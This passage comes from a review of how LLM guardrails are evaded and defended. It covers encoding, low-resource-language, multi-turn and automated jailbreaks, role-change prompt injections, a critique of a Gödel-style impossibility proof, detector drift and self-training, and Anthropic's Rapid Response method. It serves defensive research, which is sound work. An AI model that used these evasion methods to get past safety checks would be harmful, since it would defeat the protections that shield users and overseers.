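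PromptGuard's low false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the researchers used. OR-Bench prompts mention sensitive subjects but don't try to manipulate the model. Galinkin and Sablotny found that PromptGuard flagged about half of the harmless prompts from online jailbreak communities.

### Why these attacks get through

Disguising a request helps an attacker only if the main model can still understand it. Large models learn common encodings and many languages from their huge training data. Guardrails are trained on much smaller sets of labelled examples, and Yang and colleagues point out that these usually contain unsafe requests in ordinary English. A Base64 string is therefore out of distribution for the guardrail, even if the main model can decode it.

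Languages with little safety training data cause the same problem. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, PromptGuard let through all 315 Bengali requests, and Llama Guard's prompt check let through 95%. Even with no guardrail, only 4.4% of these requests succeeded against Llama-3, so the failures did little damage in this test. If Llama-3's weak Bengali was part of the reason, a more fluent model behind the same guardrail would be at greater risk.

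Attacks spread over several turns get through because each message can look harmless by itself. PromptGuard let through 99.5% of the ActorAttack attempts, and GuardReasoner's prompt check let through 74%. GuardReasoner's check of the model's answers cut ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 10.7%, but Llama Guard's barely changed it.

X-Teaming was much harder to stop. It succeeded for 91 of 100 harmful goals with no guardrail, and for more than 90 with most of the guardrails in place. 64 attacks still succeeded against the best guardrail, GradientCuff, which examines how small changes in the input affect the model's tendency to refuse. A guardrail that can check a whole conversation may still fail if no single answer is clearly harmful, or if its training included few attacks that develop over a conversation.

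A detector has less to recognise when harmful content is in ordinary wording. PromptGuard stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online, many of which use recognisable role-play templates. It let through 94% of the prompts from DrAttack and from TAP, an automated method that uses another language model to write fluent prompts. The perplexity filter missed 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other attacks.

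The wording of a request does not always show whether it is harmful. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Given only the question, a guardrail must either refuse all three or risk helping the thief. Better pattern recognition would not solve this without more information about the user or the purpose.

Attackers can also target guardrails built on language models. Wang and colleagues tried 203 prompt injections on several of these guardrails, which kept giving safety verdicts but detected only a modest share of the injections. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that automated search can produce inputs that make judge models approve violations, and that retraining on such inputs can remove most of the effect.

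### Vassilev's argument that some prompt always remains

An operator can add a decoder, more languages or a check on whole conversations to a guardrail. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite list of such additions will ever be complete. The paper appeared in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. In June, NIST presented the argument as a mathematical proof that, for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompt can get past it.

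The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In a preprint, Vassilev (2025) assumes that a policy divides prompts into those the system should answer and those it should block, and that a guardrail accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the guardrail can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many prompts to block, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that should also be blocked.

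The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a large number n. For a blocked prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, T must be true for some of them.
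3. Write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops and outputs x as soon as the checker verifies a proof of T for that x.
4. This program can be short. If n is one million, writing it down takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. If the search ever stopped, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that only programs of more than a million bits can output. This is impossible, so the checker can't verify T for any x, even though T is true for some.

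The proof doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It shows that the checker can't prove some truths about the length of computer programs, but a guardrail can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The prompts in the proof also all come from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", and the proof contains no step from an unprovable fact about a blocked prompt to a harmful prompt that gets through.

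A guardrail that refuses everything illustrates this gap. It has a single rule and blocks infinitely many prompts. The theorem applies to it because some of those prompts have unprovable facts about program length, yet no attack can get past it. The theorem therefore does not imply that every finite guardrail lets some attack through.

Vassilev's definition of an aligned system does exclude such a guardrail, because it requires the system to process acceptable prompts too, but his proof never uses that requirement. A theorem closer to the public claim would have to use it, and would also have to show that no program can correctly classify every prompt as acceptable or unacceptable under the policy. Any guardrail that always reached a decision would then make mistakes, and one that never blocked an acceptable prompt would have to let some harmful ones through. Such a theorem would be hard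 to prove for a real policy, which people write in ordinary language and interpret case by case.

### Whether the proof covers statistical classifiers

Vassilev says the result applies to every kind of AI system because all of them rely on computation. A classifier like PromptGuard is a finite program, but it doesn't work like the checker in the proof. It computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so it can block a prompt without proving anything about it, and an unprovable statement doesn't force it to allow one. It can also mistakenly block a harmless prompt or allow an attack. Which prompts get through depends on its training data, its threshold and how the operator handles uncertain cases.

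*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and states the assumption about proofs more explicitly. Its verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements, and a program can list the theory's proofs one by one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, such a theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

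Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. This doesn't follow either, because the unprovable part may be only the claim about K(x). For example, if a policy requires only that answers stay under 100 words, a program can check that by counting, however complex the prompt and answer are. Hasan's result also concerns acceptable cases that a verifier fails to certify. If a guardrail allowed only what it could prove safe, these failures would cause false alarms but wouldn't let attacks through.

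Real systems also limit prompt length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens, the number of possible prompts has more than five million digits. That number is finite, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for every prompt, provided the policy defined one. Nobody could build or test such a table, as Vassilev notes, but the obstacle is practical rather than logical.

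Vassilev offers a second theorem for this finite case, that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify, but its proof has a flaw. If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the statement T is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot verify T, but T would also have to be true.

His broader claim that any useful guardrail has gaps may still be right. Language is ambiguous, attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways, and every guardrail in the tests above missed some attacks. These are good reasons to expect gaps, but they come from experience with real systems, not from Gödel's theorem.

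### The cost of finding a way through

Even a sound proof that a successful prompt exists would not show attackers how to find it, as Vassilev stresses about his own argument. In practice, one imperfect guardrail can still be much more useful to a defender than another.

Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past guardrail A, one in ten million gets past guardrail B, and each attempt costs an attacker one cent. If attempts are independent, a success costs $1 on average against A and $100,000 against B. B's operator would also have millions of failed attempts that could reveal the attacker. Both guardrails can be defeated, but far fewer people could afford to defeat B.

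By this standard, LlamaGuard did especially poorly on encoded text. Encoding a prompt in Base64 requires no search and no knowledge of the guardrail, yet 88 of the 100 encoded prompts in the *AdaptiveGuard* test got past LlamaGuard. X-Teaming also succeeded most of the time, but it required another language model to run and revise a conversation for each harmful goal.

A universal jailbreak that works on several products can be worth a lot of effort to find, because people can reuse it. NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon afterwards.

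Vassilev recommends three measures to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford, and accepts that this will be expensive for defenders too. Red teams, which attack the system on the defender's behalf, should search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers should update the guardrails whenever someone finds one. Operators should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, because some attacks will still succeed.

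A guardrail with known gaps needs updates whether or not a perfect one is possible, and distribution shift adds new gaps over time. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends making testing routine by automatically running a set of predefined attacks whenever developers change a model, a prompt or an agent's configuration.

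Such a set would have exposed LlamaGuard's weakness against Base64 before release. It cannot replace the red team's search, because it covers only attacks that someone thought to include. It also needs plenty of harmless prompts, since an update that stops more attacks can add false alarms, as fine-tuning apparently did in *DecipherGuard*.

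## How a detector goes out of date over ten months of jailbreaks

How often a guardrail needs an update depends on how quickly attacks change. Piet and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of California, Berkeley, measured this by training a detector on one month of prompts and testing it on the nine months that followed. Real traffic from a chatbot company would be the best test data, but researchers can't get it because of privacy restrictions. The team therefore assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. These data show how fast a detector went out of date in the early days of public chatbots, and attackers have changed their methods since.

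### Simulating how jailbreaks spread

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website that no longer runs. The researchers downloaded 188 saved copies of it from the Internet Archive and found 76 universal exploits that fitted in a single message. The copies also recorded users' votes, which the researchers assumed rose or fell at a steady rate between copies. An exploit enters the data on the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), which the researchers treat as the day it became widely known.

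For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random to simulate what users might have tried. Each draw had an equal chance of representing a novice, who tends to use whatever is popular, or an experienced user, who follows whatever is rising. The chance of drawing exploit i out of m exploits is

wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

w is the exploit's net votes for a novice and the growth rate of those votes for an experienced user, with negative values counted as zero. For example, if three exploits have 60, 30 and 10 net votes and are gaining 1, 1 and 8 votes a day, a novice picks the third exploit 10% of the time and an experienced user picks it 80% of the time. Each type of user makes half the draws, so the third exploit makes up 45% of them.

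The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, one of the collections Galinkin and Sablotny used to test NVIDIA's detector. Piet and colleagues found JailbreakHub's labels too unreliable for training or testing detectors. Of 2,674 different prompts labelled as jailbreaks, only 938 were universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long stories meant to draw explicit content from a model, and some contained no exploit. Nearly all the universal jailbreaks came without a harmful request. The team added a different one to each, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising a few requests.

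The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a record of conversations between the public and a chatbot. To remove hidden jailbreaks, the team ran each prompt through Mistral-7B, a small open model. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation service flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused would still be labelled harmless in the data. Even a few such errors could matter, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector can flag only about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts.

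### The decline of a fixed detector

The team built the detector by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to label prompts before the main model answers them.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of attacks soon after training and 5.5% by the last month. The data contain roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so the number it missed grew from about one a month to about 21. Its confidence in the hardest jailbreaks also fell gradually over the nine months, which suggests that attacks changed in small steps.

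The decline is smaller at a looser threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% of attacks in the last month. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) gives a more extreme example of the threshold's effect. One detector for Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.935, meaning a random attack had a 93.5% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless prompt. Yet it caught 57% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and only 12.5% at 1%.

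Harmless prompts change over time too. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, found that changes in format, such as wrapping text in JSON, mainly increased false alarms. A detector could therefore get worse when customers start pasting in a new kind of document, even if attackers do nothing new.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

An operator could pay people to label every new prompt and retrain the detector each week, but this would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead:

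1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. Over the next week, the detector labels every new prompt as an attack or as harmless.
3. The team adds all these prompts to the training set and treats the predicted labels as correct.
4. The team trains a new detector on everything collected so far and uses it for the following week. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

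Over the whole test period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The self-trained detector, which used no human labels after the first month, missed 0.3%. A detector that the team retrained each week with correct labels also missed 0.3%, so more human labelling would have made almost no difference.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a detector places each prompt on a line from 0 to 10 and flags everything above a boundary. Harmless prompts lie between 0 and 2, and the first month's attacks lie between 8 and 10. Training puts the boundary at 5, halfway between the two groups. The attacks then move towards the harmless prompts.

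| Round | Attacks lie between | Boundary in use | Attacks flagged | Boundary after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 8 | 5 | All | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 and 6.5 | 4 | All | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 and 5.5 | 3.25 | All | 2.75 |

If the attacks were spread evenly, a fixed detector with its boundary at 5 would miss three quarters of them by round 3. The self-trained detector catches them all because each step was small enough for the old boundary to label the new attacks correctly.

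If attackers jump straight from the first month's attacks to those of round 3, the boundary is still at 5, so the detector labels three quarters of the new attacks as harmless. Retraining treats those labels as correct, so the boundary doesn't move and the detector keeps missing the same attacks, however often the team retrains.

A detector can fail even when attacks change gradually. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that in the worst case a detector's error, measured as ramp loss, can double every two rounds of retraining. An error of 1% could grow to 16% after ten rounds. The proof covers detectors retrained only on each round's new data. Piet and colleagues keep all the earlier data, including the month that people labelled, which probably limits how much the error grows.

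Malware researchers have met the same problem, which *ADAPT* (2025) calls self-poisoning. Wrong labels make the detector worse, and it then produces more wrong labels. In one test in *MORPH* (2024), a malware detector updated with its own labels had an F1 2.65% lower than one left unchanged.

Piet and colleagues had similar problems when they used fewer human labels, retrained less often or chose a cheaper model. The table gives the share of attacks missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

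| Detector and schedule | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector, one month of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Full detector, one week of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Full detector, one week of initial labels, every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month of initial labels, weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
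| Classifier on top of an unchanged Llama model, one month of initial labels, weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In three of the five rows, self-training did worse than no retraining. Those differences may be due to chance, because the team ran most of the tests only once and the fixed detector's score has a margin of error of two percentage points. The gap between self-training and human labels is more consistent. With human labels, every version missed 0.3% or less, so the models could learn the new attacks, and wrong labels must explain most of self-training's failures.

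An attempt to save money by retraining on only the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about also backfired. The miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, presumably because the detector's labels are least reliable for those prompts.

An operator can't spot self-poisoning from the detector's labels, because they contain the same mistakes. People would have to check a sample of the labels or confirm new attacks before each retraining.

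### Checking what else an exploit can unlock

Self-training works only when new attacks resemble old ones. To find attacks that don't, Piet and colleagues built active monitoring, which tests whether an exploit works, regardless of its wording. It starts after the main model has answered. If OpenAI's moderation service classifies the answer as harmless, the process ends, because running the remaining steps on every prompt would cost too much.

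If the answer is harmful, GPT-4o mini separates the exploit from the payload and replaces the payload with a placeholder. It did this correctly for 95% of jailbreaks in a separate test. The system then fills the placeholder with ten known harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each version to Mistral-7B. Mistral refuses these requests when they come without a jailbreak, so a harmful answer suggests that the exploit works. The moderation service judges each answer and identifies the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If the ten answers cover at least five types, the system reports a jailbreak.

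Counting types of harm works better than counting harmful answers. Suppose a user asks for a long violent story and the model writes it, but the prompt contains no universal exploit. When the system inserts its own requests, Mistral may ignore them and write the violent story ten times. All ten answers are harmful but of the same type, so the prompt scores only 1. A working universal exploit would produce answers to the different requests and score much higher.

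At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempts, which implies that about 15% of attempts never produced an answer that the moderation service flagged. Some of the exploits in those attempts were weak, but others worked when the researchers combined them with different requests. Piet and colleagues expect monitoring to catch an effective exploit on a later use if it becomes popular, but its earliest users may still succeed.

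At the same false positive rate, the self-trained detector missed only 0.2% of all attempts. But it did far worse on two automated attacks that were absent from its training data, flagging 12% of prompts made with GCG and 9% of those made with AutoDAN. Active monitoring caught 59% and 40%. It missed many of the rest because GPT-4o mini could not separate the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish. The test used 2,800 prompts but only 56 exploits, so these rates are less certain than you would expect from 2,800 prompts.

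The main dataset provides much less evidence. Piet and colleagues report that 57% of the attacks missed by the self-trained detector produced harmful answers, and that monitoring caught 75% of those. These percentages fit a total of just seven missed attacks, with four producing harmful answers and monitoring catching three of those four.

The researchers suggest using active monitoring to alert human analysts. They doubt it is accurate enough to retrain a detector automatically, because its false alarms would enter the training set as attacks. These false alarms included requests to summarise a passage about parents' awareness of child abuse and to shorten the biography of a self-described amateur shark wrestler.

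At a false positive rate of 1%, false alerts would far outnumber real ones wherever attacks are rare, so analysts would need a way to reduce their workload. Grouping alerts by exploit would help, since a popular jailbreak appears many times in almost the same words. Once analysts confirm a new exploit, they can add it to the detector's training set, perhaps along with generated variants.

### Whether attacks still change in small steps

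The self-trained detector's low miss rate partly reflects how the researchers built their data. About 3,000 prompts use just 74 of the 76 JailbreakChat exploits, so each of those exploits appears about 40 times on average. The payload changes each time but the rest of the wording stays the same, whereas real users often edit what they copy. This repetition makes self-training easier, because an exploit the detector learns one week will probably appear again the next.

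The detector may also have learned to recognise where prompts came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained attack classifiers on 18 datasets. The main classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but only 0.912 on datasets it had not trained on. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. In the Berkeley data, nearly all the attacks come from jailbreak-sharing communities and the harmless prompts come from WildChat, so a detector could also separate them by source.

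More recent dated records exist for prompt injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected web pages that a browser agent (a model that uses websites on a person's behalf) read between September 2025 and September 2026. They classified 30,552 distinct injections by type, position on the page and goal, and counted the combinations of these three that had not appeared before.

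| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 481 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 523 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 595 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 614 |

In 2026, a new combination appeared about once in every 116 injections. Attempts to change the model's role grew from 21.4% of injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. These changes look like the gradual kind that suits self-training. But the collection probably understates sudden changes, because it could include a page only if an existing classifier or one of 25 text patterns had flagged it. The quarterly figures also do not measure how a fixed detector's accuracy changed.

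Some jailbreaks have changed more abruptly. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor deployed a guardrail on 30 March 2026 and by the end of June had found three new jailbreak techniques that got past it. One rewrote requests in classical Chinese and another used mathematical symbols. Self-training would probably struggle with changes that large.

### Attackers who do not fit the assumptions

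Piet and colleagues studied only universal jailbreaks that people write by hand and send in a single message. Universal jailbreaks remain important. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, all of which work as templates for different requests. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

However, 19 of the 28 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. Active monitoring could easily miss these, because the moderation service may not recognise a harmful answer in cipher and a model as small as Mistral-7B may be unable to follow the cipher. The researchers chose the 28 to cover a broad range of techniques, so the collection doesn't show how common ciphers are among ordinary attackers.

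Attacks over several turns are also a problem for both Berkeley methods. The detector judges one prompt at a time, and GPT-4o mini would struggle to extract an exploit that an attacker had spread over ten messages. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues observe in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing defences typically focus on single-turn attacks.

The assumption that attackers are unaware of the detector is especially doubtful for a public service, where people can see that they have been blocked and try again. Chen and colleagues tested repeated attempts against a small detector they had trained to protect a browser agent. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, 84.2% succeeded, compared with 93.6% without the detector. Self-training could make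 this worse, because any attack that the detector mistakes for a harmless prompt becomes a training example labelled harmless.

Attackers who keep revising their prompts can evade detectors that judge prompts one by one, but their repeated attempts leave evidence. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* therefore proposes comparing whole batches of prompts with normal traffic. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed a related test for a stream of attacks, which raises an alarm if no known attack method explains the recent prompts.

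Their test uses the main model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt is from typical examples of each known method. It then calculates roughly what share of those examples are at least as far away. Suppose there are 100 examples of a method and only one is as far away as the new prompt. The result is

p = (1 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.02

The evidence against that method is −log p, or about 3.9. If 50 examples were at least as far away, the evidence would be about 0.7. The test averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the system raises an alarm and sends later prompts for stricter review.

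The test detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and a version that uses the stream's whole history detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing guardrail, the system intercepted a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both versions expect a stream of attacks from one method at a time. Real attacks arrive mixed with harmless prompts, so an operator would first have to separate them. After an alarm, the operator could stop relying on the detector's labels and ask people to label the new attacks.

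## Learning from one example in the Rapid Response experiments

When an attack technique is new, the people who label it may have only one or two examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guardrail can learn from so few.

Researchers at Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published the Rapid Response paper in November 2024. By then, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and a decade of similar research on image classifiers had made little progress. The researchers therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, find them quickly, and block the whole class of similar attacks.

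Self-training, which the Berkeley team used, works only while the current detector can still label new attacks correctly. Rapid response could also cope with a sudden change, because something other than the guardrail identifies the attacks that got through. But it can't protect against the first uses of a new jailbreak.

### How one attack becomes a thousand

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak could easily pick up the wrong feature, such as the subject of the harmful request. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write more attacks like the one they had observed. They call this jailbreak proliferation:

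1. The model receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request.
2. It summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak.
3. It writes a new prompt that applies this strategy to the new request.
4. The system repeats these steps for many harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

The training data includes the new prompts, labeled as attacks, and harmless prompts from WildChat. The payload varies across the new prompts while the exploit stays similar, so the exploit becomes the more reliable sign of an attack. Like proliferation, automated red teaming uses language models to write attacks, but it searches for new strategies instead of staying close to a known one.

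The copies were often inaccurate. In one case, the model was supposed to ask about a bomb but asked how to build a device that warns neighbours of an emergency. The paper presents another copy as a good one, although it is about suicide and was supposed to be about identity theft. The model may have taken the subject of suicide from the attack it was imitating. These mistakes probably do little harm as long as the copy still contains the exploit. If the exploit is missing too, an ordinary prompt could end up in the training data labelled as an attack.

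### Five ways to store what an attack teaches

The team compared five defences. All of them use the observed attacks and the copies, but they store the information in different forms.

| Defence | What it stores | What it does with a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | A list of regular expressions | Blocks the prompt if any expression matches |
| Fine-tuned guard | A small addition to the guard's weights | Scores the prompt and blocks it above a threshold |
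| Classifier on embeddings | A weight for each number in an embedding | Scores the prompt's embedding and blocks high scores |
| Similar examples | The attacks themselves, with their embeddings | Shows the guard the five most similar attacks and lets it decide |
| Protective suffix | Short reminders, each written for one attack | Adds a reminder to the prompt and sends both to the main model |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text rules, with up to five tries for each attack. The researchers' program rejected any rule that missed the attack or matched a known harmless prompt. Claude also wrote the suffixes, which remind the main model of its principles without telling it to refuse. Of the five defences, only the suffix leaves the final decision to the main model.

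The researchers fine-tuned the guard with LoRA, as in *DecipherGuard*. They made one pass over about 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The embedding classifier is simpler than the random forest in NVIDIA's detector. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted each harmless prompt five times as heavily as an attack when training this classifier.

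An operator who finds a mistake can delete a single rule, stored attack or suffix. The effect of one training example on the guard's weights is much harder to isolate, so the operator would have to retrain the guard without that example.

### Six attack strategies and their variants

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark with six attack strategies. Each defence learns from examples of all six and is then tested on new attacks that use the same strategies. It is also tested on variants of those strategies, because real attackers change a jailbreak once it stops working.

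| Strategy | How it works | What changes in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model revises the prompt until it succeeds | Disguised wording |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | A paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the model to warn about harmful content instead of refusing | An additional instruction |
| Many-shot | A long prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | More examples |
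| Crescendo | A conversation moves gradually towards the forbidden subject | Encoded messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | A different code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench. The researchers drew 100 for training and 100 for each test, with no overlap, unlike in *DecipherGuard*.

The defences protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all now old models. Llama-Guard-2-8B, a guard from Meta, screened the prompts before they reached the main model. The researchers checked prompts instead of answers to keep the delay short. Another language model judged which attacks had obtained a harmful answer.

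Llama-Guard-2 blocked every many-shot attack in its original form, so the researchers modified the attack to manipulate the guard too. The modified attack still never worked against GPT-4o, and they left that combination out.

### What one example achieved

After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants. The paper also expresses these results as factors of more than 240 and more than 15. To convert a percentage cut into a factor, divide 1 by the share of successful attacks that remain:

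same strategies: 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250

variants: 1 / (1 − 0.936) ≈ 15.6

The first result is 250 rather than 240 because of rounding. A 240-fold reduction is a cut of 99.58%, which rounds to 99.6%.

The factors of 240 and 15 make the gap between the tests look larger than it is in practice. Across both tests, 1.3% of attacks still succeeded. If attacks had originally succeeded equally often in each test, the success rate would have fallen from about 38% to roughly 0.15% on the same strategies and 2.4% on the variants. Each test has about 1,700 attempts, so the factor of 240 may depend on only two or three successful attacks, and two more would have lowered it to about 140. The factor of 15 is less sensitive to chance, because around 40 variants would have succeeded.

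Proliferation accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the guard only on the observed attacks, repeated to keep the training set the same size, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests. The drop from 12% to 1.3% with proliferation must therefore come from the variety of the copies, not from longer training. Proliferation also roughly halved the success rate of attacks against the text rules and the embedding classifier. Without proliferation, the suffixes did better than the fine-tuned guard, and adding it improved them little.

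The quality of the copies had a less consistent effect. The researchers tried generating them with models of 8 billion to 405 billion weights. For the fine-tuned guard, moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The other defences gained little from stronger models.

The benchmark does not show whether the guard would recognise a seventh strategy. The variants also could not adapt to the updated guard, because the researchers had fixed them in advance. A real attacker can keep revising a prompt after each refusal, as in Chen and colleagues' browser agent test. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how rapid response works may design attacks to evade it.

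### Why text rules did worse on the variants

After one example per strategy, the text rules nearly matched the fine-tuned guard on the same strategies, and both cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 15. On variants of those strategies, the rules lost much more of their effect than the guard did.

Learning from one example probably works because attacks made with the same strategy share wording and layout. ReNeLLM, for example, puts different requests into the same few kinds of table or program. A regular expression that matches the surrounding text will catch the next attack, whatever the request. Proliferation helps because it gives Claude many versions of the attack to write rules from.

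The ReNeLLM variant removes that surrounding text by putting the request in a paragraph. The Cipher variant switches to Morse code, so a rule that matches long rows of numbers would miss it. Rules should work better against the Skeleton Key variant, which keeps the original instruction and adds another.

The embedding classifier also did considerably worse on the variants, presumably because a different format or code shifts the whole embedding. The fine-tuned guard's performance dropped less. Llama-Guard-2 was already trained to recognise harmful requests, so it may only need to learn that a familiar kind of harm can appear in a new form. Showing it similar examples also worked relatively well on variants, which supports this explanation.

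An operator could still use text rules as a stopgap, because they need no training run.

### The effect on harmless prompts

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, partly because they adjusted its threshold after training to keep its refusal rate on the training data the same as before.

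The test was also easy in two ways. The guard had trained on other harmless prompts from WildChat, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped it. They also used a version of WildChat with inappropriate content filtered out, which excludes many of the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms, such as a novelist's request for a violent scene. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the guard handles harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

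As text rules accumulate, they can also block many harmless prompts together, even if each rule blocks very few. If each rule matched one harmless prompt in 100,000, a single rule would have about a 94% chance of matching none of the 6,000 harmless prompts in the researchers' collection. But 6,000 such rules could together block up to 6% of harmless prompts. An operator would therefore need to test the full list as well as each new rule.

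*Membrane* (2026), a later paper, describes a guardrail that tries to reduce false alarms by storing each attack pattern with a similar but harmless request. On AgentHarm, a safety test for AI agents, it refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks. Other guardrails with memories that grow over time refused 28% to 53%, and fixed guardrails refused 73% to 85%. Even 7% would be far too high for a public service, though the harmless tasks in this test are presumably harder to tell from attacks than ordinary requests are.

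### Whether anyone notices the first success

Rapid response depends on developers noticing successful jailbreaks. The experiments do not test this, because each defence receives examples that the judge has already identified as successful. Peng and colleagues assume that such a judge can examine answers after the user has received them, when there is time for slow checks or human review.

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, the first model released under the company's AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company looks for successful jailbreaks by running slower, more accurate classifiers on past traffic, paying outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and hiring firms to watch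 public forums and black markets. When it finds one, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, using proliferation among other techniques.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards from $1,500 to $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and get better answers. It also states that adjusting a classifier could often take one to ten days, while responding to an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months.

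The rewards reach only people willing to report what they find, and the hired firms can find only jailbreaks that someone shares or sells. If a skilled attacker keeps a jailbreak private, the company has to find it in its own traffic. Suppose its monitoring has a one in five chance of recognising each harmful answer, independent of the others. The attacker then gets an average of five answers, including the one that triggers the first alert, and has an 11% chance of getting ten without an alert (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The chances may not be independent, though, because a cipher that hides one answer from the monitoring would probably hide the others too.

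The harm an attacker can do before the fix depends on how many answers they need. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and collects about one a day. If the first alert comes after five days and the fix takes another ten, the attacker has about 15 of the 40 by then. An attacker who needs only one answer gets it on the first day, so the fix can only stop others from repeating the attack.

Peng and colleagues likewise warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause substantial damage. It suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as a swear word, before using it for something dangerous.

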